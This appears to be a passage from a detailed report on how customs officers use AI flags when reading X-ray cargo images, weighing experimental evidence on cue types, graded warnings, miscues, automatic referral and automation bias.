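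Utpat and colleagues describe a system in India where officers read the image themselves and receive the software's results at the same time, then mark the image "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The officer makes the whole judgement, but has to consider results from several models. One proposes tariff codes for the goods, another locates objects, another assesses whether the load is as uniform as the declaration implies, and another compares the expected weight with the declared goods. Cigarettes hidden in a load of air fresheners, one of the finds the paper mentions, could set off several of these models at once. An officer might then treat the same patch of the image as several separate pieces of evidence.

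India scans only consignments that its risk system has selected, so its officers should start out more suspicious than officers at a portal that scans every truck. Utpat and colleagues report that the system has raised the "hit rate", meaning the share of the models' predictions that led to a discovery.

The American programme seems to be at an earlier stage. FedScoop's *CBP still working toward anomaly detection algorithms at the border* describes a 2022 privacy document that outlined a pilot for 2023 and 2024 and offered developers around a million images of trucks and cars. One expected algorithm would detect whether a truck or trailer was empty. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) still described CBP as working toward algorithms that would find anomalies and prioritise those images for human review, which would create a ranked queue.

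In January 2026, Sabatino told Congress that AI "reduces the time needed for manual image review", according to FedScoop's *CBP advancing use of scanning tech as ICE pulls some staffers away*. Sabatino's written testimony for the same hearing instead describes this as something that new money will make possible, which fits better with what CBP did next. In April, CBP used its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) to ask companies what they could offer for detecting anomalies, altered vehicles and contraband, and for checking images against manifests. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CBP was interested in tools that highlight areas of an image and assign risk scores. It also wanted separate algorithms that would fit into its own systems, and a shorter average examination. The request does not commit CBP to anything. In June, Senator Maggie Hassan called it a positive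 but insufficient development, according to MeriTalk's *Hassan Presses CBP Commissioner on Delays in NII Technology Deployment*, though her main complaint was that scanners were arriving too slowly.

CBP asks for a "human-in-the-loop" approach, which rules out very little. An officer is in the loop if she reads every image with a flag beside it, and also if she reads only the quarter of images that the software passes to her. "Reduce manual image analysis", Sabatino's phrase for the aim, is just as broad. CBP could have officers read fewer images, spend less time on each, or stop reading only the easiest ones, such as those of empty trailers.

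Officers do need some kind of relief. CDO Magazine quotes the April request as saying that the data from increased scanning "can be overwhelming for human operators". At the January hearing, Sabatino said that 13 percent of passenger vehicles and 37 percent of commercial vehicles were scanned. CBP's targets for southwestern land crossings by the end of September 2026 were 40 percent of passenger vehicles and 70 percent of commercial vehicles. If the two sets of figures cover similar crossings, and traffic and the number of image readers stay the same, officers would have about half as much time for each truck image and about a third as much for each car image.

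At CBP's remote command centres, the software's output would presumably go to the person reading the image, and the officer in the booth might receive only a request for a search. In that case, she could not tell whether the image reader had recognised something in the load or had just passed on a flag. The image reader might not be an officer, since a bill in the U.S. Senate (2025) would staff regional command centres with civilian image technicians.

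### Marking the place or only the image

Psychologists call a mark on the suspicious area of an image a *direct cue*, and a warning that the image contains something suspicious, without its location, an *indirect cue*. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, compared the two using X-ray images of cabin luggage. Twenty of their 140 participants worked without support. The others had direct cues, indirect cues, or a system that let them choose either kind or none, with the reliability of the support set either low or high.

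Direct cues had a clear advantage in both detection and speed. Letting participants choose their level of support brought no benefit, because they simply settled on the level they liked. An administration that lets officers configure their own displays should not expect better decisions as a result.

An indirect cue leaves the officer to search the entire image. If she finds nothing, she cannot tell whether the software was wrong or she missed something. This should be a bigger problem than in the experiment because containers are so large, although the participants did not read cargo images. A direct cue is also less useful if the box covers a third of the load. Some flags have no location. If the software flags a load declared as furniture because it does not look like furniture, the evidence is the whole image.

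### Plain and graded warnings

Graded warnings are meant to show how confident the software is, which a plain flag leaves out. Zhou (2026) tested them in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, using simulated software for subway baggage. The plain version showed "Danger" or "Safe". The graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images the software was less confident about. In both versions, a red rectangle marked any item the software had detected. Separate groups used software that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and 30 percent of the images contained a forbidden item.

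Zhou's expected message frequencies for the 90 percent software show how much the extra grades should be worth.

| Message | Appears on images with a forbidden item | Appears on harmless images | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "Danger" | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Plain "Safe" | 10% | 90% | 1/9 |
| Graded "Danger" | 80% | 4% | 19 |
| Graded "Warning" | 10% | 6% | 1.75 |
| Graded "Possible safe" | 7% | 10% | 2/3 |
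| Graded "Safe" | 3% | 80% | 1/24 |

At 90 percent reliability, Zhou's participants did worse with four graded warning messages than with two plain ones. A person who used the messages well should do better with four. The participants' d′ was 1.87 with graded warnings, below the 2.56 of the software alone, whereas with plain warnings they beat the software by about 11 percent. At 70 and 80 percent reliability, the difference between the formats was not significant.

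This is weak evidence against graded warnings. Zhou had usable data from 18 participants, all graduate students, so the result at 90 percent comes from six people. The design may also have put the graded version at a disadvantage. "Danger" had the same definition in both formats, although it was about twice as strong as evidence in the graded one. "Warning" also sounds like a call for action, but it should have changed the participants' minds very little. At a crossing where 1 truck in 1,000 is illicit, a graded "Danger" from this software would raise the probability that a truck is illicit to 1.8 percent, and a "Warning" would raise it only to just under 0.2 percent.

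An administration that wants to use grades could avoid part of this problem by telling officers how often searches at each grade have found something. It could also assign each grade a different response, such as requiring a search for the highest grade and a longer look for the next. A percentage score like DIRVA's is a graded warning with a hundred steps, so officers will need even more help interpreting each step.

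### Whether highlighted explanations help

Developers often present a highlighted area as an explanation, which should let the user check whether the software reached its verdict for a good reason. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this idea on images of chocolate bars. In each of two experiments, 30 people looked for a faulty bar in a mould of 81, with help from simulated AI. Every AI-supported trial gave them the AI's verdict, and in half of these trials a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

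The second experiment used only faults that were hard to see. When the box was in the right place, participants missed 1.9 percent of the faults, compared with 32.7 percent when they had only the verdict. When the box marked an intact bar instead of the fault, they missed 54.1 percent, compared with 29.3 percent with only the verdict. Total errors nearly halved, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent, because there were 70 well-placed boxes for every 15 misplaced ones. On these figures, boxes would reduce the number of missed faults if at least 45 percent of the boxes on faulty moulds were in the right place. That threshold is low, but people would presumably react differently to boxes that were wrong half the time.

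False alarms matter more for customs, since nearly every flag on cargo is a false alarm. Participants took 3.1 seconds to deal with a false alarm that came with a box and 4.1 seconds without one, and they made no more errors. Eye tracking showed that they saved this time by looking at less of the mould, spending 2.1 seconds on the area outside the box instead of 3.9. This did no harm with chocolate, because a glance at a bar is enough to see that it is intact. An odd shape behind a row of cartons often takes longer to judge, so officers may not be able to dismiss false flags as quickly.

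A red box also explains little, since it shows where the software found something but not what or why. How far an officer can trust the box depends on the kind of program. The Indian system uses an object detector called YOLOv7, which locates objects as part of detecting them. Other programs classify the whole image, and a separate algorithm then estimates which areas influenced the result. Müller and colleagues point out that different algorithms of this kind can highlight very different areas for the same classifier. An officer could therefore reject a correct flag because the highlight is on something harmless.

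Some goods are illegal only when undeclared. A highlight cannot show whether they were declared, so the officer still needs the declaration beside the image.

### Reading the image before seeing the flag

In Müller's experiments the AI's verdict appeared before the image, and in Zhou's the message appeared with the image. Neither study can therefore show whether people use advice better after forming their own view, so the case for making officers read the image first has to rest on reasoning rather than these results.

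Under Bayes' rule, it makes no difference whether the flag or the officer's reading comes first, because their likelihood ratios can be multiplied in either order. For people, the order could matter a great deal. An officer who searches the image before seeing the flag cannot use it as a substitute for searching, and she has no reason to favour one part of the load because she does not know where the software's box will be. The administration also gets two separate readings of every image, which would help it measure how far the errors of officers and software overlap.

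However, having the officer read each image before seeing the software's result saves no reading, and it adds a second step whenever the two disagree. The software and officer from the example would disagree on about 31 percent of images. In 22 percent, the software would flag a load that the officer had just cleared, and in the other 8 or 9 percent, she would suspect a load that the software had not flagged. Almost all of these loads would be harmless. An officer who reopens hundreds of images and finds nothing may stop taking the second look seriously. She may also be slow to overturn a verdict she has already recorded.

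Officers with 30 minutes to check a train of 60 wagons have little time for this. It seems more practical for a sample of images, or for cargo already in secondary inspection, where each decision matters more and there is less to read.

### Sending flagged cargo straight to search

At some airports, screeners examine the flagged area and decide whether the bag needs a search, while at others flagged bags are automatically sent for a search. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested how well certified screeners used on-screen flags when bombs were hidden inside electronic devices. Experts simulated the flags by drawing frames on the images by hand, with a hit rate of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 9 percent. The screeners knew these rates. Of the 98 screeners in the analysis, some worked without flags, some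 with flags on devices screened separately, and some with flags on devices left inside bags.

The top two rows of the table give the published results, and the others are calculated from the published rates. The rows for automatic search also depend on the assumption that screeners would have read the unflagged images the same way if every flag had led to a search.

| | Device screened separately | Device left in bag |
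|---|---|---|
| Flagged bombs that screeners cleared | 42% | 54% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners cleared | 60% | 82% |
| Bombs found when screeners judge the flags | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs found if every flag leads to a search | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless images sent to search when screeners judge the flags | 9% | 3% |
| Harmless images sent to search if every flag leads to one | 17% | 12% |

The screeners and the software together found fewer bombs than the software would have alone. Automatic referral makes sense in this situation, and Huegli and colleagues recommended it, along with continued careful reading of every image for bombs the software misses. They did not test automatic referral as a separate condition. The images were unusually hard. Joint performance was better in earlier studies, including one by Hättenschwiler and colleagues from 2018, and Huegli and colleagues attribute the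 difference to the way electronic devices conceal the parts of a bomb. Automatic referral has less benefit where screeners can recognise the target more easily.

The screeners' judgement helped separate correct flags from false ones. With devices in bags, they acted on 46 percent of the correct flags and only 8 percent of the false ones, so a flag they upheld was much more likely to be right than one they dismissed. But they demanded too much evidence for a threat as serious as a bomb. An airport could also tell screeners to search whenever they are unsure about a flag, which would keep some of their judgement. The experiment does not show whether they would follow such an instruction.

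Container searches take much longer than bag searches, so the same rule would be a far greater burden on customs. Even at the airport software's false alarm rate of 9 percent, the rule would send about 9,000 of every 100,000 trucks to a needless search.

Automatic referral looks more reasonable for narrow detectors of very dangerous goods. Suppose that 1 truck in 10,000 carried a weapon, and that the early neural network for small metallic threats performed as well on real traffic as in its test, where it flagged only 0.8 percent of harmless images. Automatic referral would then lead to about 810 searches per 100,000 trucks, and nine of them would find a weapon. Many administrations would accept 90 searches per weapon found, but they probably would not accept that many for each find of undeclared cigarettes.

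A flag could also automatically refer a container for a check that is cheaper than unloading, such as a second scan from another angle, a dog search or a density meter reading. Officers could then open the container only if that check also found something. Fewer false flags would lead to unloading, but officers would miss anything the cheaper check cannot detect.

### Clearing cargo unseen

Zhou's experiment included a mode in which the software hid every image it labeled "Safe", leaving participants to check only those labeled "Dangerous". At 70 percent reliability, it would hide 58 of every 100 images, including 9 of the 30 with forbidden items. At 90 percent, it would hide 66, including 3 of the 30. Participants with the 70 percent software said in interviews that this was unacceptable. Those with the 90 percent software were willing to delegate and rated this mode highest for trust, although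 only one of the five trust measures differed significantly between modes. Zhou did not compare detection in this mode with the others because participants never saw some of the images, so their willingness to delegate is weak evidence of whether the mode would be safe.

The cost of automatic clearance is easier to estimate. In the example, an officer who also read the 74,950 images without a flag would find about eight more illicit loads and needlessly detain about 1,950 harmless trucks. At the assumed costs, the net gain is about $1.1 million, or $14 per image. Reading an unflagged image is worthwhile if the officer's time and the truck's wait cost less than $14. Each reading is worth less if officers read these images carelessly or tend to miss what the software misses, and more if a miss might do much more harm than the assumed $250,000.

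Containers declared empty are a much better candidate, and CBP's interest in recognising empty trailers is consistent with this. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 containers declared empty is not. Out of 100,000, the program in the 2016 review, with its false alarm rate of 0.7 percent, would flag about 800, including 99 of the 100 that are not empty. If officers left the other 99,200 images unread, they would miss one container that is not empty. But a few kilograms of drugs inside a wall or floor are harder to detect than a load of goods, so the real number of misses could be higher.

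Smugglers would also have reason to learn what the software clears. If it releases a load once, it will probably release the next one packed the same way, and no officer will notice that such loads have become more common. An administration could counter this by having officers read a random sample of the cleared images and search some of those loads.

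## Examining an image that carries a flag

When an officer opens an image with a box drawn on it, she judges the marked area, searches the rest of the load, compares what she has seen with the declaration, and decides whether to detain the cargo. Suppose the software has drawn its box on the front wall of the truck carrying wardrobes, but the cigarettes are among the cartons in the middle. This is a miscue, a flag on a harmless area of an image that has illicit goods somewhere else.

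The object in the flagged area may be a steel bracket, an old repair or the edge of a hidden compartment. To find out which, the officer can enlarge the area, change the contrast and check whether the same shape appears elsewhere on the trailer. The cartons need a different search, because she has no hint of where to look and the only sign may be a fine texture. The declaration helps her interpret that texture, which would be normal in a load declared as cigarettes but not in one declared as wardrobes. ACXIS gives checking goods against the transport declaration as the reason for X-raying containers.

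The simulator built for the ACXIS experiment put all of this on one screen. In the example Sterchi and Visser reproduce, the waybill lists one upright piano and twelve cream separators, with their tariff codes. The software has drawn a frame labelled "cocaine" on the scan, and an indicator lights up to show that there is a frame. The officer can zoom in, adjust the image, press OK or NOT OK, and rate her confidence from 1 to 5.

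The officer can misjudge the image in two ways. She may accept the wrong flag and detain the truck because of a bracket. Or she may correctly recognize the bracket, feel that she has dealt with the image, and release the truck without searching the cartons properly. Accepting the flag might even lead to the cigarettes if the search team unloads the whole truck, but if the team only drills into the front wall, it will find nothing and may let the truck go.

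### What remains after dismissing a flag

Probability theory shows how carefully the officer should search the cartons. Suppose that 200,000 trucks cross the border and 1 in 1,000 carries contraband, half of it hidden in the truck's structure and half in the freight. The software looks only for anomalies in the structure, with the 75 percent hit rate and 25 percent false alarm rate from the ACXIS test. If its errors are unrelated to the freight, it will flag a quarter of the trucks with contraband in the cartons, the same share as for trucks without contraband.

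| | All trucks | Share of all trucks | Flagged trucks | Share of flagged trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband in the structure | 100 | 0.05% | 75 | 0.15% |
| Contraband in the freight | 100 | 0.05% | 25 | 0.05% |
| No contraband | 199,800 | 99.9% | 49,950 | 99.8% |

The flag triples the probability of contraband in the structure but does not change the probability of contraband in the freight. An officer who finds only a bracket should therefore search the cartons as carefully as she would on a truck without a flag. If she stops searching every time she finds the bracket, she will release all 25 of the flagged trucks with contraband in the freight. An officer with the 61 percent hit rate assumed earlier would have caught about 15 of them by searching the freight properly.

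She will not learn this from experience. Of the 49,975 flags on trucks with nothing in the structure, only 25 are on trucks with contraband in the freight. If she searched the rest of the load after dismissing each wrong flag, there would be contraband to find only about once in 2,000 searches. The same is true of unflagged trucks, but with those she has not just dismissed a flag, so she may be less inclined to think she has finished.

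### The ACXIS experiment with customs staff

In the ACXIS study of 2017, which used simulated flags, Sterchi and Visser divided the 46 Dutch and 21 Swiss customs employees into three groups. The control group had neither training nor flags, the second group trained and took its tests without flags, and the third trained and took its tests with flags. All three groups took one test at the start of the study and another at the end.

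The two training groups agreed to practise on the simulator for 15 minutes twice a week for four months, or eight to nine hours each if they missed no sessions. The images became harder after every three to four hours of practice. The project made the images by scanning cigarettes, weapons and imitation drugs and merging these scans by computer into real scans of Dutch cargo.

Each test had two parts. In the first part, all the illicit goods were in the freight. Cigarettes, weapons and narcotics appeared in eight images each, and the flags were for those three kinds of goods. In the second part, half the illicit goods were in the container's structure and half in the freight, but the flags marked only anomalies in the structure.

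In the first part, people with flags found more illicit goods than people who had trained without them, and raised no more false alarms. The benefit was larger for guns than for cigarettes or narcotics. Sterchi and Visser suggest this is because the guns were small and easy to overlook without a frame around them. Training also raised the hit rate without changing the false alarm rate, and helped about equally with all three kinds of goods. Open Access Government (2016) reports that an earlier study of cargo screeners found a similar benefit from weekly training, along with shorter average inspection times.

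The flags helped about as much before the four months of training as after. Staff who had never worked with these flags could evidently use them straight away, and practice did not make them noticeably better at using them. An administration therefore has reason to want both training and flags, since training improves what officers find by themselves and flags help them find more.

In the second part of the test, people shown flags on the structure found more of the goods hidden there but missed more of those hidden in the freight. Sterchi and Visser think the flags may have drawn attention towards the structure and away from the freight.

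That could have happened in two ways. A frame on a harmless wall may have led people to stop searching that image too early. Or people may have started spending more time on the structure in every image, even those without a frame, because the software repeatedly drew their attention to it. The published results do not separate images with a wrong frame from images with none, so they do not show which explanation is right. Hiding each frame once the officer has judged it might help if wrong frames were to blame, but it would do little about a general habit of looking at walls.

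Detection of drugs in the freight may also have fallen by more than the test could measure. Sterchi and Visser describe buttons for OK and NOT OK but no step in which people pointed to what they had found. If there was no such step, someone who rejected a container because of a harmless wall would have scored a hit whenever the freight contained drugs.

### Whether structure flags are worth having

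Suppose that structure flags raise the hit rate by g percentage points for goods in the structure and lower it by l points for goods in the freight. If a share s of illicit loads uses the structure, the flags increase the total number of finds only when

s·g > (1 − s)·l.

In the test, s was one half, so any gain larger than the loss was worthwhile. If only one smuggler in five uses the structure, the gain must be more than four times the loss. The ACXIS results cannot be put into this formula because Sterchi and Visser give hit rates only as bars in a chart, and only for the first part of the test. Smugglers might also respond to structure flags by moving their goods into the freight, where the flags had made officers worse at finding them.

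An administration would probably run all four detectors together, which ACXIS did not test. Freight flags might restore some of the attention that structure flags take away, but they would also add clutter. If freight flags and structure flags each appeared on 25 percent of harmless images, and their errors were independent, about 44 percent of those images would carry at least one wrong flag.

### How much weight the ACXIS results can bear

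The study is unusual in using both customs staff and cargo images, but the only published account is a short one in CASRA's newsletter, *Science & Security* (2017). CASRA is a Swiss research centre that built the simulator and supplies X-ray training to customs services, so it has an interest in the finding that training works, although it also reported the awkward result about structure flags.

The Dutch control group consisted of administrative staff, so it differed from the Dutch training group in occupation as well as in training, which weakens the comparison between the two. The difference in occupation does not affect the comparison between people who trained with flags and those who trained without them, whom the researchers had matched on a test of recognising objects in X-ray images. The Swiss control group did not have this problem, and training improved detection in Switzerland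 too.

The groups were small, with about 15 people in each Dutch group and seven in each Swiss one if the researchers divided the participants evenly. The first part of each test had eight guns, so finding or missing one changed a person's hit rate for guns by 12.5 percentage points. The finding that flags helped most with guns is therefore less secure than the finding that they helped overall.

Flags were right far more often in the test than they would be at a border crossing. People who had to dismiss hundreds of flags for each correct one might pay much less attention to them, which would reduce both the benefit of flags in the structure and their harm in the freight. Testing this would require a trial with working software in ordinary traffic. In July 2023, Dutch Customs was still running its own algorithms in non-operational test environments, with semi-operational tests planned for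 that autumn.

### Miscues at the airport

The best evidence on miscues comes from a 2025 experiment with professional airport screeners, which again used simulated software. Huegli and colleagues asked 112 screeners to look for bombs, guns and knives in colour images of cabin bags, and analysed results from 99 of them. The software looked only for explosives. It flagged 48 of the 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75 percent, and produced 32 false alarms among the other images, a rate of 7 percent.

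Each screener judged 534 images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Every screener saw the same number of wrong flags, but which bags had them depended on the screener's group. One group saw them only on harmless bags. Another saw them only on bags with a gun or knife outside the flagged area, so every wrong flag was a miscue. For the third group, the wrong flags were split evenly between the two kinds of bags.

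| Group | Wrong flags on harmless bags | Miscues on bags with guns | Miscues on bags with knives | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Mixed | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% |

Wrong flags did not measurably impair the search for bombs, and the small differences in the last column were not significant. The screeners also did much more than approve the software's flags. Even if the miscue group found every flagged bomb, it must have found at least 68 percent of the unflagged ones to reach 92 percent overall.

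Both groups that saw miscues missed significantly more knives than the group that saw only false alarms. Huegli and colleagues put the difference at about 8 percent but show the hit rates only in a chart. The effect was smaller for guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. The miscue group found guns about as well as the false alarm group, though the mixed group did somewhat worse.

The figure of 8 percent probably understates the effect of a single miscue, because most knives had no wrong flag beside them. The miscue group saw miscues on half of the images with knives. If its hit rate for knives was 8 percentage points lower, and all of the loss was on those images, each miscue lowered the chance of finding the knife by 16 points. The mixed group saw miscues on only a quarter of the images with knives, so the same overall loss would mean 32 points per miscue. These are upper estimates,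 because some of the loss may have occurred on images without flags. The statistical evidence for the knife effect is also modest.

Huegli and colleagues suggest that the mixed group may have done as badly as the group with twice as many miscues because the miscue group could learn a rule. In the miscue group, a wrong flag always meant that there was a weapon elsewhere in the bag, so a screener who recognised an innocent object inside the red frame had an excellent reason to keep looking. In the mixed group, this was true of only half the wrong flags. At the crossing in the earlier example, it would be true of about one in 2,000, so customs officers would have far less chance of learning the rule than either group.

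Huegli and colleagues also expect miscues to do more harm in real work, where targets are much rarer than in their test. The size of cargo images is another reason to expect more harm, since an officer who searches only inside the box leaves far more unsearched in a container than in a cabin bag.

### Why screeners stop looking

The usual explanation is that people who have found and explained something suspicious tend to stop searching. Huegli and colleagues relate their result to research showing that people miss a second target more often when it is a different kind of object from the first one they found. A screener who has just been thinking about explosives may be poorly prepared to notice a thin blade.

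Response times do not clearly support the idea that miscues cut searches short. Shorter searches might have led to faster answers in the groups that saw miscues, but there was no significant difference. The screeners may instead have spent the usual time on the image, but too much of it inside the frame and too little outside. Huegli and colleagues did not record eye movements but recommend doing so in future work.

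Earlier studies found larger effects. In a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, described by Huegli and colleagues, students looked for knives in greyscale images of luggage with help from a simulated system. Correct marks helped the students, especially when the system was reliable, but they missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place. Radiologists looking for breast cancer also benefited less from software when its marks were misplaced. The 2025 screeners may have done better because they were professionals, or because colour makes weapons stand out. Cargo officers get less help from colour, so the greyscale results may be relevant to them even though the participants were students.

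Marking the suspected object on an image has advantages that can outweigh the danger of what Goh (2005) calls attentional tunnelling, in which the mark narrows the search too far. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* compared a green circle around the suspected object with a green border around the whole image. People used the circle more sensibly than the border. After the aid was taken away, those who had used the circle also did better than a control group, especially if they had used the more reliable version.

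A likely reason is that people with the circle spent more time looking at the target itself, as their eye movements showed, and this could have helped them recognise it later. Customs officers might not learn as much, because most of the boxes they study will surround harmless objects. They could get better at recognising harmless objects such as brackets, which has some value, but practice images with known contraband seem a surer way to teach them what contraband looks like.

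### When officers accept a wrong flag

The experiments are more reassuring about the other failure, in which an officer detains cargo because of a wrong flag. In the first part of the ACXIS test, flags did not raise the false alarm rate, although a quarter of harmless images were flagged. The airport screeners in the 2025 experiment acted on correct flags far more often than on wrong ones, and their overall false alarm rate did not exceed the software's 7 percent.

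Officers' overall false alarm rate can stay the same even if they detain different loads. They might accept some wrong flags but become less suspicious of harmless loads without flags. Traders whose cargo the software wrongly flags would then bear more of the delays. Sterchi and Visser do not report false alarms separately for flagged and unflagged images. An administration could easily do so with its own records, because it learns the result of every search.

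The screeners who saw only miscues were less likely to act on a wrong flag than the other two groups. Huegli and colleagues take this as evidence that these screeners recognised the miscues and adjusted. Part of the difference may come from how the experiment measured compliance. Screeners had to click on the object they thought was forbidden, and a response counted as compliance only if they clicked on the flagged area. A screener who saw a gun beside the red frame would click on the gun, whereas one who suspected a harmless bag had no real weapon to click on. The miscue group could therefore have scored lower on compliance without being any better at judging the marked object.

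A wrong flag is presumably harder to dismiss when it marks a pen, which can look like a knife from some angles, than when it marks a pair of socks. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested this in *Some cues are more equal than others* (2019) with 120 psychology students and a simulated aid that was right either 72 or 91 percent of the time. They expected people to do better when the falsely marked objects looked nothing like weapons.

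The abstract reports the opposite, with worse performance and more compliance when the marks were implausible. It also recommends training to reduce "the negative effect of plausible cues", which does not fit that result. The study therefore doesn't reliably show which kind of wrong flag does more harm. The two kinds may also have been too similar for a clear test. In a pilot study, people rated the plausible objects at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the implausible ones at 0.25.

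People may also contribute less of their own judgement when the software is good. In Zhou's 2026 subway experiment, participants given plain warnings had a sensitivity about 70 percent higher than that of the software alone when the software was right 70 percent of the time. The gain was 41 percent when the software was right 80 percent of the time, and 11 percent with the best version. These figures are rough because each group had only six students. They also do not show that people deferred to the software, because better software leaves fewer errors to correct.

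### Telling officers to search the whole image

The simplest remedy for miscues is to instruct officers to search the rest of the image after judging a flag. Two researchers from the 2025 experiment recommend this in a later issue of CASRA's *Science & Security*, but they did not test it, and their experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would work.

Before the test, Huegli and colleagues told the screeners that a flag could be wrong while a gun or knife was elsewhere in the image. The screeners then practised on 66 images with the same pattern of errors as the test, and saw the right answer after each one. The groups that saw miscues still missed more knives. An instruction to search everything would make the duty clear, and supervisors could repeat it, but professional screeners presumably already knew that they were supposed to look at the whole bag.

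Explaining the software's weaknesses did not help in the 2019 student experiment either. Chavaillaz and colleagues told half of the participants that the software might mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two looked alike. This made them slower and did not improve their detection. The explanation concerned the marked object and not the rest of the bag, so the experiment tested only a related remedy.

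A change to the procedure might work better than a reminder. The officer could first record what the marked object is. The software would then remove the box and prompt her for a separate verdict on the rest of the load, which would make the second search a task of its own. An officer in a hurry could still enter the second verdict without looking, just as she could ignore a reminder.

Testing these procedures would take little equipment. An experiment could give the same miscues to three groups, one with an ordinary display, one with a written instruction and one with two separate verdicts, and compare how many targets each group found outside the box. It should also measure the extra time each procedure takes. If the second verdict takes ten seconds and a quarter of 100,000 images carry a flag, officers would spend about 70 more hours on those images.

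### Sending every flagged image to search

The paper on the 2025 experiment recommends instead that screeners send every flagged bag to a secondary search and still inspect the image themselves. Huegli and colleagues did not test this either. Under this rule a miscue could even be useful, because a misplaced flag would still send a bag containing a threat to be searched.

Whether the searchers then find the knife depends on what they do with the bag. Secondary screening at an airport can mean opening the bag by hand or testing it for traces of explosives. A trace test would correctly show no explosives but would not reveal the knife. The screener at the X-ray machine might also look less carefully at a bag if she knows someone else will check it.

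The same problem could arise with the truck of wardrobes. If the search team is told only where the software drew its box, it may test the front wall with a density meter, find a bracket and release the truck. The miscue would then have misled the search team as well as the image reader. A referral would need to include the image reader's own verdict on the freight, and the team would need instructions on how much of the load to examine when the flagged spot turns out to be harmless.

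Unloading every flagged truck completely would solve this, but needless searches would then take even more work. Huegli and colleagues expect computed tomography scanners, which build three-dimensional images, to bring false alarm rates at airports down to 5 percent or less. Even at 5 percent, officers would needlessly unload about 5,000 of every 100,000 trucks.

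## Releasing cargo the software did not flag

When the software flags nothing, an officer has no marked area to check, so if she doubts the result she has to search the whole load. This is hard even with a suitcase, and containers are more cluttered. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* explains that nearly every object in a baggage X-ray is partly transparent, so overlapping items change one another's colour and obscure one another's edges, leaving few visual cues to guide the search.

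The software is also nearly always right when it does not flag a truck, mostly because contraband is rare. If software with the ACXIS error rates screened trucks at the hypothetical crossing where 1 truck in 1,000 carries contraband, 99.97 percent of the trucks it did not flag would be harmless. But a program that never flagged anything would be right for 99.9 percent of trucks. An officer who releases unflagged trucks for months without trouble therefore learns almost nothing about how good the software is.

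She will seldom hear about the unflagged loads that are illicit. If she reads 200 unflagged images a day, about one every 15 working days will show an illicit load. The earlier calculation gave a hit rate of 33 percent on unflagged loads for an officer who weighs the software's output correctly. At that rate she would detain one such load about every nine weeks and release two others in the meantime.

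An officer may wrongly release cargo the software did not flag for three reasons. She may search less carefully because nothing is marked. She may overlook a threat because she almost never sees one, which would also happen without software. Or the developers may never have designed the software to find that kind of threat. The experiments below come from simulated cockpits, breast screening and baggage search, and none used cargo images.

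### Events the computer did not announce

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the term "automation bias" to a study of pilots in a simulated flight by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The pilots made *omission errors*, failing to act because the computer did not announce a problem, and *commission errors*, following a wrong recommendation. Releasing an illicit load because the software did not flag it is an omission error.

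In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people miss more events with an aid than without one. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. Half had a simulated aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce 6 of 100 events. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

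Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent among students without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid 65 percent of the time.

Excessive faith in the aid does not fully explain these errors, because students relied on it for much of their monitoring even though they underestimated it. On average, they thought it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent.

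Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. The harm was concentrated in the few events the aid missed. Cargo software might miss many more, since the simulated ACXIS software missed a quarter of illicit loads. But people might also watch more closely if they knew how often it missed.

The 41 percent is not an estimate for customs. The joystick task needed constant attention, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. In X-ray screening, the image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes this difference between screening and older watchkeeping research.

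Competing tasks are central to Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) account of complacency, in which people with several things to do move their attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. They describe complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, "with attention playing a central role" (quoted in Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020, *In Automation We Trust*). A cargo officer may have a declaration to check, a booth officer waiting for an answer and more trucks in the queue, each of which gives her a reason to move on from an unflagged image.

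In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. She told some students they must check every recommendation, taught some about both kinds of error, and showed some the word "Verify" beside each recommendation. The students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31 percent. Having a partner made no significant difference, and neither did the instructions or the prompt. Teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

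The "Verify" prompt failed because it appeared beside recommendations and so could not appear for an event the aid had missed. A reminder attached to flags in cargo software would likewise not appear for cargo the software did not flag.

### Cancers without a mark

Breast screening is a closer comparison, because the reader examines a still X-ray image for something rare. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied professional readers using the R2 ImageChecker, real software that marks suspicious areas. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the software's marks, and 19 others with similar experience later judged the same cases without them. Thirty of the cases had cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the software had missed 20 of the 30.

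| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place, recalled | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place, recalled | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no mark, recalled | 21% | 46% |
| Harmless cases with no mark, wrongly recalled | 6% | 12% |

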